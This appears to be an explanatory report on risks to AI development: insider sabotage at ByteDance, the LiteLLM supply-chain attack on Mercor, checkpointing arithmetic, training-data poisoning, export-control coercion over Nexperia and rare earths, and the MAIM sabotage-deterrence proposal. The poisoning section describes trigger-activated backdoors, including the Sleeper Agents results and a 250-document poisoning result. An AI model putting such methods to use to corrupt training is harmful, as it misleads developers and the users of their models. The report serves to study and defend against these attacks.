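Insurance has become much more expensive. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so data centre owners have to buy separate cover. For a $30 billion project insured at full value, a one-percentage-point rise in the premium rate would add $300 million a year. Analysts cited by Tiền Phong think the cost of insurance and security may lead some companies to choose Singapore or India instead.

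Continued construction is weak evidence that investors are unconcerned, because they made most of these commitments before the war and would lose money by abandoning half-finished buildings. New commitments are better evidence. In September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030, but only $2 billion of that was new. Tahir Gok, a consultant on digital infrastructure in the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that several international developers had said their boards were more cautious about investing further in the region.

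## ByteDance and Mercor: sabotage and extortion in model training

An attacker can reach an AI developer through the people who write its training code, the outside software used to run that code, or the data used for training. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with training jobs. In 2026 criminals planted malicious code in a free software package called LiteLLM, which let an intruder into Mercor, a supplier of training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Neither attack appears to have damaged a leading AI model.

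### ByteDance: an insider in the research team

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 and confirmed the dismissal in October, after the story spread on Chinese social media. It said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to Futurism. He worked on ByteDance's advertising technology team. The South China Morning Post reported that the company said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

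Social media posts described much greater harm, with more than 8,000 GPUs disrupted and millions of dollars lost. ByteDance denied the GPU claim and called the reported losses "grossly exaggerated", according to International Business Times' *TikTok Owner Fires Intern For Sabotaging AI Research, Downplays Damage*. Fortune nevertheless stated a $10 million loss as fact in the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*.

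In November ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), it alleged that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the target as the company's infrastructure for training large language models. That fits ByteDance's denial only if the research project shared equipment with those models but the tampering did not reach them. It is unclear how the lawsuit ended.

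The amount ByteDance sought in court is better evidence of its loss than its denial in October. It wanted the denial to reassure the public, but in court it had a reason to claim everything it could prove, and it asked for about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million. It may still have lost more than it claimed, since a former intern could hardly pay $10 million. At $3 per GPU-hour, the sum it sought would rent 8,000 GPUs for less than two days.

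The intern already had access to the project, so a firewall could not have kept him out. But ByteDance could identify him, dismiss him and take him to court, which companies can rarely do to a remote attacker. It is unclear whether the tampering crashed the training jobs or let them finish with bad results.

### From a security scanner to the AI laboratories

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many different AI models through a single interface. Developers usually download it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software. Attackers first compromised Trivy, a tool from the company Aqua that checks software for known security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as one step in the automated process they use to build and test new versions.

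In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), identified three weaknesses that let the attack spread. LiteLLM had not pinned the Trivy scanner to an exact version, so its system ran a compromised copy. All the system's steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, which the compromised scanner could read.

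On 24 March 2026 the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious code searched each computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Some victims may never have chosen to use LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically.

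Developers normally download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to the security company Snyk, cited in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Even one million downloads a day would mean about 28,000 in 40 minutes.

Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, was one of the companies that installed a malicious version. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The notice also says Mercor quickly detected and blocked the activity, although the intruder had access for six days.

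An AI lab that bought data from Mercor therefore depended on the security of Trivy, whether or not it used Trivy or LiteLLM itself. A lab can inspect its own software and question its direct suppliers, but it would have had little reason to ask Mercor which scanner LiteLLM's developers used.

*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious LiteLLM versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The Australian Federal Police estimate that the wider campaign, which also hit other software, affected more than 1,000. Although the police figure covers more attacks, it is lower, probably because not everyone who installed the malicious code had anything stolen.

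Researchers link the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. In August, police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to the group. The police estimate that the group stole more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, and that victims will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026).

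### The extortion claim and the customers' response

Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, soon claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan reported that the gang put the theft at up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to include workplace messages, support tickets and two videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its contractors.

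The Record reported the claim as only hundreds of gigabytes. Four terabytes would be about 13 times the police's minimum estimate for the whole TeamPCP campaign, so either that minimum is far too low or Lapsus$ exaggerated. The larger theft was technically possible, since copying four terabytes in six days takes a connection of about 60 megabits a second, which many homes have.

It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups, much as access brokers work with ransomware gangs. It is also unclear how much money Lapsus$ wanted and whether Mercor paid.

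Unconfirmed reports suggested that the data stolen from Mercor included some customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects. A competitor can learn from a training dataset which skills a laboratory is trying to teach its models and how the laboratory judges a good answer.

A spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and begun an investigation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta could get training data elsewhere, including from Scale AI, nearly half of which it had bought in 2025. Mercor was valued at $10 billion, but it was not a chokepoint like TSMC or ASML.

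By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over claims that the breach had exposed contractors' job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputed the claims and called them speculative.

In June Mercor (2026) announced that its investigation had found a "very limited" impact on customers' information, because many customers had the work done on their own platforms. It said that only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. Either Meta had resumed work by then or Mercor was not counting it as a frontier lab. Mercor had a strong incentive to reassure its customers, but they could easily have contradicted a false claim about their own orders.

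Mercor has said that the intruder downloaded data but has not mentioned any changes to it. If an intruder had altered the experts' answers, the laboratories might have trained models on the altered answers without knowing.

### How often to save a training run

Large training runs stop often even without sabotage. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even so, the cluster did useful training more than 90 per cent of the time.

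A developer limits the loss from each interruption by saving checkpoints. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes more work when the run stops. Let S be the time each save holds up training, M the average time between failures, and t the interval between saves. Saving takes up a share S/t of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so repeating lost work takes up a share t/2M. The total is:

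S/t + t/(2M)

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives a rule that the computer scientist John Young published in 1974:

t = √(2 × S × M)

For Llama 3, 54 days divided by 419 gives a failure about every 186 minutes. If a save takes one minute:

t = √(2 × 1 × 186) = about 19 minutes

Saving and repeating work would then each take about 5 per cent of the time. The formula leaves out the time needed to restart the machines, so each of Meta's saves probably paused training for less than a minute.

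Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., Meta, 2024) projects that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. The table applies Young's rule to both cases.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Time per save | Best interval | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (measured) | 186 minutes | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
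| 131,072 (projected) | 14 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 38% |
| 131,072 (projected) | 14 minutes | 5 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 11% |

The rule is less accurate when failures are almost as frequent as saves, but the table shows why developers of very large models need saves that take seconds. Newer systems also recover faster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 per cent of its time on productive training.

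A saboteur who only crashes a well-run training job therefore achieves little. Doubling the failures on the Llama 3 cluster would raise the lost time from about 10 to 15 per cent, provided the developer shortened the checkpoint interval to 14 minutes. That would add roughly three days to a two-month run. Engineers would probably notice eight extra crashes a day, although they might mistake a single extra crash for another hardware fault.

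### When the run continues but the result is wrong

Silent corruption is damage to a training run that causes no crash or error message. It can come from a faulty chip returning wrong results, someone altering the code, or bad data. It also happens by accident. Meta traced six of the 419 interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent data corruption in hardware. Google wrote in its first Gemini report, in 2023, that it expected such faults to affect training every week or two.

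Checkpoints saved after the corruption began also contain the damage, so they do not limit the loss:

work lost = time from the start of the corruption to its discovery + time from the last clean checkpoint to the start of the corruption

Consider again a hypothetical developer that pays $720,000 a day, or $500 a minute, for 10,000 GPUs and saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes. An ordinary crash destroys about 9.5 minutes of work, worth $4,750. Suppose someone alters the code on day 20 and the team finds out on day 30. The developer has saved about 760 checkpoints in those ten days and can trust none of them. It has to repeat ten days of training at a cost of $7.2 million, about 1,500 times as much as an ordinary crash.

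Saving every five minutes could recover at most a few more minutes of clean work, while finding the fault after one day would cut the loss to $720,000.

The team also has to work out when the corruption began. If it can only narrow the start to between days 15 and 20, it must go back to day 15 and lose $10.8 million. If it deletes checkpoints after a week, it has no clean copy and must start again from day 0, at a cost of $21.6 million. Keeping one checkpoint from each day would avoid a full restart without storing hundreds of copies.

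Going back is not always necessary, because training tolerates many small random errors and a developer may be able to correct a minor problem with further training. But the developer has to know what went wrong before judging whether the model is safe to keep.

Sabotage that nobody detects could be worse still. If it spoils an experiment, researchers may conclude that a good idea doesn't work and abandon it. Months of work in the wrong direction may set them back far more than the wasted computing, so a rival company or state might prefer undetected sabotage to a visible crash.

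### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model without breaking into the developer's computers, by getting harmful examples into its training data. This attack, called data poisoning, can make the model worse overall or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger.

Developers collect much of their data from web pages they do not control. Carlini and colleagues estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that for $60 they could have taken control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large public datasets. They did not poison either dataset.

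Even a much smaller share may be enough. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that including about 250 poisoned documents in a model's training data made it produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number stayed about the same for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numerical values in a model), although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

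An attacker who had to poison one document in every 10,000 would need 100,000 poisoned documents in a dataset of a billion. If 250 are enough whatever the size of the dataset, collecting more clean data does not weaken the attack. The researchers did not establish whether this holds for much larger models or for more harmful behaviour, and making a model give subtly bad advice is harder than making it produce gibberish.

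Further training does not always remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. But the researchers controlled the whole training process, so they did not show that an outsider could insert such a backdoor.

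Ordinary tests may miss poisoning too. Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 per cent of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as an unpoisoned one on standard medical benchmarks.

In all these experiments, the researchers either controlled the training or stopped before any training took place. A real attacker would have to get the poisoned examples past a developer's filters without knowing what the filters remove or how the developer will train the model afterwards. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by some 30 governments, states that it has not been established whether tampering is feasible in practice. The experiments show that some kinds of poisoning work if the data gets into the training set, but they don't measure how often a real attacker could get it there.

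Attackers may find it easier to corrupt training data through a supplier such as Mercor than through the web. Developers often use experts' answers late in training, when a small number of examples can strongly affect how a model behaves. They also tend to trust data they have paid for more than data from an unknown web page. A dishonest contractor could submit bad answers without hacking anything, though developers can catch some of these answers by giving the same question to several people.

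### What the proposed checks would catch

Developers can record where each item of training data came from, who produced it and when it entered the training run. They can also store a hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the item. A hash would reveal changes made to an expert's answer after delivery, but not that the answer was bad from the start. Good records also make recovery cheaper. If one contractor's work turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find the first training step that used it and return to the last checkpoint before that step.

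A digital signature serves a similar purpose for code, by showing that the holder of a particular secret key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software). Signatures can stop an attacker who steals only the password for publishing files, but not one who can change the code before the developer signs it.

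LiteLLM also separated its testing and publishing steps and planned to use credentials that expire quickly. In October attackers compromised LiteLLM again by another route. In May the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but did not cancel the key, which an attacker later used to take control of all LiteLLM's code repositories, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

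The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Microsoft found that the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

A company that waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided both attacks, because PyPI blocked the March versions after 40 minutes and the October version was available for about two hours. Dholakia and Jaff proposed such a waiting period for LiteLLM's own dependencies. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions.

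Developers can detect faulty hardware and some kinds of sabotage by rerunning selected training steps on other machines and comparing the results. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 says the company reran steps that produced suspicious measurements. It reran about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those reruns revealed hardware corruption.

A developer can also pick steps at random, so that a saboteur cannot predict which ones it will check. If it repeats one step in 1,000 and sabotage affects n steps, the chance of checking at least one affected step is:

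1 − 0.999ⁿ

This gives a 63 per cent chance of detection if 1,000 steps are affected and more than 99 per cent if 5,000 are, and adds only 0.1 per cent to the computation. But small rounding differences can make two untampered runs disagree, so the developer needs software that produces repeatable results. The check also needs a clean copy of the code, because rerunning altered code would give the same wrong answer. It cannot detect poisoned data, because the second run would use the same data.

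Separation of duties means that no one person can both make and approve a sensitive change. A second researcher might have spotted harmful code at ByteDance if the intern had submitted it for review, but not if he could change files directly on the training machines. The company would also have had to restrict that access and keep logs he could not edit. These controls slow down researchers who change their code many times a day, so a laboratory may apply them strictly to its largest training runs and leave small experiments less protected. ByteDance said the intern had interfered with a research project, where the controls are likely to be weakest.

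## Export restrictions and the Nexperia dispute: how governments use supply to coerce

A government can stop a factory abroad by withholding its supplier's export licence. In October 2025, China restricted exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips with a Chinese owner, and carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Five days after the restriction, China announced rules on rare-earth metals that could have affected makers of AI chips. It suspended those rules a month later under a truce with the United States.

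### The rare-earth rules

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in strong magnets and in sputtering targets, the blocks of material that chipmaking machines use to coat wafers with thin films. China dominates refining, with estimates of its share ranging from about 70 per cent in Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) to 91 per cent in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026).

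On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) extended its export licensing system to goods made in other countries. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) covers certain magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets. A company anywhere in the world would need the ministry's permission to export one of these products if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of its value. The notice treats Taiwan as foreign, so a Japanese supplier would have needed a Chinese licence to send such parts to TSMC.

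At that threshold, a $20,000 motor needs a licence if it contains $20 worth of the listed metals. A complete $200 million EUV machine would have to contain $200,000 worth, which seems unlikely, but ASML's suppliers would still have needed licences for many smaller parts.

The law firm Jones Day, in *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), calls this China's first detailed account of how it would apply its export controls abroad. Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* shows that the rules closely follow American ones, which also cover foreign goods with American content. The usual American threshold for such content is much higher, at 25 per cent.

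China would in principle refuse licences for military use. It would decide case by case on goods used to develop or make logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for making them, and on goods for research on AI with potential military uses. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall well within the 14-nanometre threshold. The memory threshold describes flash storage rather than HBM, but Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* still expected the rules to affect South Korean chipmakers' main products.

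Case-by-case review is a flexible form of pressure because officials can approve one chipmaker's supplies and delay another's without changing the rules. According to SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls* (2025), the ministry said it was protecting national security and defended controls on goods with both civilian and military uses as common international practice.

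The timing suggests that China also wanted something from Washington. On 29 September the United States had issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. President Trump responded to the rare-earth rules by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on critical software exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

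Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October. The United States postponed the Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspended its October rules until 10 November 2026, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025). The 0.1 per cent threshold was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so no company had to comply with it before the suspension.

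### The extensions of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on new rare earth controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended a separate pause until 27 January, this one on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China had imposed the ban in December 2024, which observers widely saw as retaliation for American chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

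Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China had suspended the restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its general licensing system. China still prohibits exports for American military use.

The truce may not last. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20 per cent on China. It has also been restricting Chinese access to advanced AI chips through data centres abroad, and China has warned of countermeasures, according to a UBS analyst quoted by Freedom Bunker. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, about four weeks before the pause on the rare-earth rules ends.

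### The Dutch order and China's response

Nexperia's chips perform basic functions in cars and household electronics. The company makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut, package and test the chips. The Chinese company Wingtech took a majority stake in Nexperia in 2019. Wingtech is on the American export blacklist, according to BISI's *Nexperia Crisis*, so the Affiliates Rule threatened Nexperia too.

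On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order concerning Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which the government had not used since 1952. The order let him block company decisions that could harm production or knowledge in Europe. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) says that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving money, technology and production assets to a foreign company he controlled. It also describes plans to close or shrink the European sites. The ministry rejects reports that it took control of Nexperia.

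A day later, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam that handles company disputes, to investigate. The court soon suspended Zhang and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares under an administrator.

China accused the Dutch government of improperly interfering in a private company, and MOFCOM publicly demanded that it revoke the order and help get the directors' lawsuit withdrawn. Karremans said there had been "absolutely no pressure from the Americans", according to Dutch News' *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025). But American policy probably contributed to the dispute, since the court later found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions.

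The table gives the main steps in the dispute. Most of the dates come from MOFCOM statements and a timeline that Karremans sent to parliament (*Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September | The Dutch minister issues his order |
| 2 October | The Amsterdam court provisionally suspends Zhang |
| 4 October | China restricts exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants |
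| 26 October | Nexperia's Dutch headquarters announces a halt to wafer shipments to China |
| 28 October | Honda stops production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico |
| 1 November | China announces exemptions for eligible exports |
| 9 November | China confirms exemptions for civilian use |
| 19 November | The Netherlands suspends its order |

The Dutch ministry describes China's measure as a licence requirement, though news reports often call it a ban. The ministry says that uncertainty and long waits for licences led to shortages that stopped production at some customers. The wafer halt worsened the shortages because the Chinese plants could not package chips without wafers. The two halves of Nexperia depended on each other, and each accused the other of breaking the supply chain.

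Honda, which reported some of the clearest losses, expected to ship 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America, according to WardsAuto. It put the cost of the shortage at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to Adnkronos' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025). If nearly all of that came from the unshipped vehicles, Honda lost about $9,000 on each one because it couldn't get chips that often cost a few cents.

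### A company split in two

The shortages eased after both governments backed down, but Nexperia's Chinese operations no longer follow instructions from the Dutch headquarters. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The court's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, describes the production chain as "severely disrupted".

Wingtech sued in Dongguan, the Chinese city where Nexperia has its main packaging plant, seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control over the company. In August the Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Nexperia then sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for $2 billion, according to Wingtech.

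The two courts have since issued conflicting orders. On 2 November the Dongguan court barred Nexperia from selling certain shares and intellectual property. On 11 November the Amsterdam court prohibited Wingtech from using that ruling to block such sales and set fines of up to €300 million for breaking its orders, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China.

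Nexperia and its Chinese plants are each working to replace the other's supply. Evertiq reports that Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia, in the Philippines and at outside manufacturers, while the Chinese plants have been qualifying local wafer suppliers. Another cutoff would therefore probably do less harm than the first.

### What Nexperia can show about AI supply

The Nexperia dispute involved ordinary chips, not AI accelerators, and the reported stoppages were mainly at carmakers. The case shows that a government can halt production on another continent within a month by restricting a single packaging site, and that a company can't easily restart a divided supply chain even after the government lifts its restrictions.

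The Nexperia dispute does not show how long AI developers could cope without new accelerators. A developer can keep using the accelerators it already owns, whereas a carmaker that lacks one cheap chip cannot finish a car. But a carmaker may find another manufacturer of a simple chip, while TSMC's customers have few alternatives. The closest parallel is server assembly, since a server also needs many cheap components.

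### American controls on chips and equipment

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips, and many of the machines that make them, to China. Washington says it wants to stop China's armed forces from using advanced computing to develop weapons and plan operations. When the United States expanded the controls in December 2024, China's commerce ministry called the move economic coercion and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

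Whether an export control is coercive depends partly on whether the target can get it lifted by making a concession. Washington used the Affiliates Rule as leverage when it postponed the rule in exchange for Chinese concessions as part of a truce. But Trump said after the truce that Blackwell chips would still not go to China, which looks more like an attempt to deny China the chips whatever it does.

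China's rare-earth rules also combined denial with bargaining. Refusing military customers could be denial, and China bargained when it suspended the rules in exchange for American concessions. A government can therefore be sincere about its stated reason for a restriction and still have other reasons.

The American controls are expensive for American companies. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to almost nothing by November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By then China had told its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips. Such a ban deepens the shortage at first, but it gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers and may shorten the time China needs to replace American chips. It also makes a later American offer to resume sales less valuable.

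Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly than controls on chips, because Chinese fabs can keep using the machines they already have. But the machine controls can last longer, because a competitor to ASML would take many years to build.

### When a cutoff can force a concession

A cutoff gives the target a reason to concede if holding out would cost more than giving way. Four quantities matter:

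- L is the target's loss for each month without supplies.
- s is the number of months its stocks last.
- T is the substitution time in months.
- K is the cost of giving way, including the political cost.

If the target expects the cutoff to last until it finds a substitute, it should give way on these terms only if:

L × (T − s) > K

The government imposing the cutoff also suffers, through lost sales and retaliation. The target's losses reach K only after s + K/L months, so the cutoff has to last longer than that. If it costs the sender M a month, reaching that point costs it:

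M × (s + K/L)

Suppose an export restriction would cost a country $500 million a month once its two months of stock ran out, and finding substitutes would take a year. Conceding would cost it $2 billion. Its losses would reach that amount after six months, two covered by stock and four at $500 million each, so the threat can work if the government imposing the restriction is willing to keep it in place for longer than that. If the restriction cost the imposing country $100 million a month, the first six months would cost it $600 million.

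If the country builds up five months' stock and cuts its substitution time to eight months, it is without supplies for only three months and loses $1.5 billion, so it should refuse the demand. An extra month's stock reduces the loss by as much as finding a substitute a month sooner.

### Applying the conditions to the two cases

Honda's plant in Mexico stopped 24 days after China restricted Nexperia's exports, which suggests that stocks and chips already in transit lasted less than a month. It is unclear how long it would have taken to replace the chips, because China began granting exemptions after four weeks. The loss fell largely on foreign carmakers, so it put pressure on the Dutch government mainly through other countries, with which Karremans's ministry was in talks almost every day.

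The Netherlands could give way and suspend its order without losing much protection, because the court had already suspended Zhang and the ministry saw no sign that Nexperia was still moving its assets abroad. The government continued to require the company to report transfers of production assets and knowledge.

After Trump and Xi met, China began to relax its restrictions, 18 days before the Netherlands suspended its order on Nexperia. The Dutch government called the suspension a response to China's goodwill. It is therefore doubtful that the shortage alone forced the Dutch to retreat, although China could have stopped granting exemptions if they had kept the order in place. China also had its own reasons to compromise, since its commerce ministry was answering questions about shortages at Chinese carmakers.

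The rare-earth rules worked mainly as a threat, because Washington made concessions before the rules for foreign goods took effect. The threat was serious because replacing Chinese supplies would take a long time. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) reports that China produced 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal under separate Chinese controls, in 2024, and that no Western project was likely to reach large-scale production within a year. But the United States had strong threats of its own, so both governments made concessions.

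A pause in export restrictions weakens the threat of reimposing them if buyers stockpile while new refineries are being built. For example, buyers with three months' stock and new refineries 36 months away would be exposed for 33 months. If they used a year's pause to raise their stock to 12 months' supply, the refineries would then be 24 months away and the buyers would be exposed for only 12 months. Rare earths suit stockpiling because a product may need only a few dollars' worth. China can limit stockpiling by licensing no more than its customers currently use.

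### Negotiating with a government instead of a gang

When a government makes a demand openly, its target can meet its officials to negotiate, which Foxconn could not have done with WhiteArmor. Dutch and Chinese officials held two rounds of talks in Beijing on 18 and 19 November, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM).

The target of an export restriction can also check whether promised supplies are arriving. The Netherlands and its partners monitored whether Nexperia's chips were leaving China, according to Evertiq's *Dutch delegation heads to China as Nexperia exports resume* (2025). The victim of a data theft has no similar way to confirm that a gang has deleted every copy of a stolen file. China could still stop the chips again, and its two-month extensions are a reminder of that, but customers would soon notice.

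A government targeted by export restrictions can retaliate because it knows who imposed them. Trump threatened tariffs on China within days of its rare-earth announcement, whereas the intruder in many cyberattacks is unknown and so cannot be threatened. The threats that Hendrycks and colleagues propose making against AI projects would also depend on knowing who was responsible. But each government can respond to the other's retaliation, and the dispute harms companies such as Honda and Nvidia that did not start it.

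A government's demands can also be harder to meet than a criminal's. Foxconn could have met WhiteArmor's demand quickly by sending bitcoin. The Dutch government could suspend its own order, but it could not make an independent court drop a case that Nexperia's directors had brought. More than a year later, that case is still open and Wingtech has not regained control of Nexperia.

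## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: a proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. There is no public evidence that a state has sabotaged a rival's AI training run, so the debate over MAIM relies on theory and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

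### Why a lead in AI might invite sabotage

The argument starts from the military advantage that a lead in AI could bring. A state with sole control of superintelligence might invent new weapons faster than anyone else and even find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear arsenals. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use that power peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances.

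If AI systems took over AI research entirely, which the proposal calls an intelligence recursion, a small lead could become a large one. Suppose two countries are six months apart and the leader's research then speeds up tenfold. By the time the rival reaches the point where the speedup began, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. Other countries would also be in danger if the leader lost control of its system.

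Hendrycks and Khoja then argue that rivals can stop such a project. Advanced training needs data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the chip supply chain has few suppliers. A government racing for superintelligence should therefore expect a rival to disable its project before it is finished. Each side has little to gain from racing, so it holds back.

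The proposal is both a forecast and a recommendation. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues for MAIM to general readers and predicts that it will become "the default regime" as governments recognise the danger. The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes on rogue data centres in 2023. The strikes were meant to enforce an international moratorium, whereas MAIM can begin without a treaty.

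### From espionage to war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a sequence of increasingly severe measures:

| Measure | Example | Their view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out what a rival's AI project is doing | Relatively easy |
| Covert sabotage | Insiders or hackers tamper with training data, model weights or chip factories | Relatively easy |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant | An option if covert sabotage is too limited |
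| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre | Probably unnecessary |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | Only in dire circumstances |

Covert sabotage could include corrupting a training run in ways that developers may not notice for weeks. This is an effective way to cause delay but a poor deterrent, because a government that blames a disappointing model on its own engineers has no reason to change its policy.

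Sabotaging a chip factory would be slow to affect a rival's training. The damage would also be hard to confine to the rival, because TSMC also supplies the saboteur's allies and often the saboteur itself.

### What Stuxnet achieved

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares covert sabotage of AI with Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that concentrate the form of uranium needed for reactor fuel or bombs. Stuxnet took over the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges and changed their speed until some broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The control network had no internet connection, so the malware probably arrived on a USB drive or a contractor's laptop.

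Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. David Sanger of the New York Times reported two years later that the United States and Israel had created it, though neither government has officially confirmed this. Stuxnet infected roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but did physical damage only where it found the arrangement of equipment used at Natanz.

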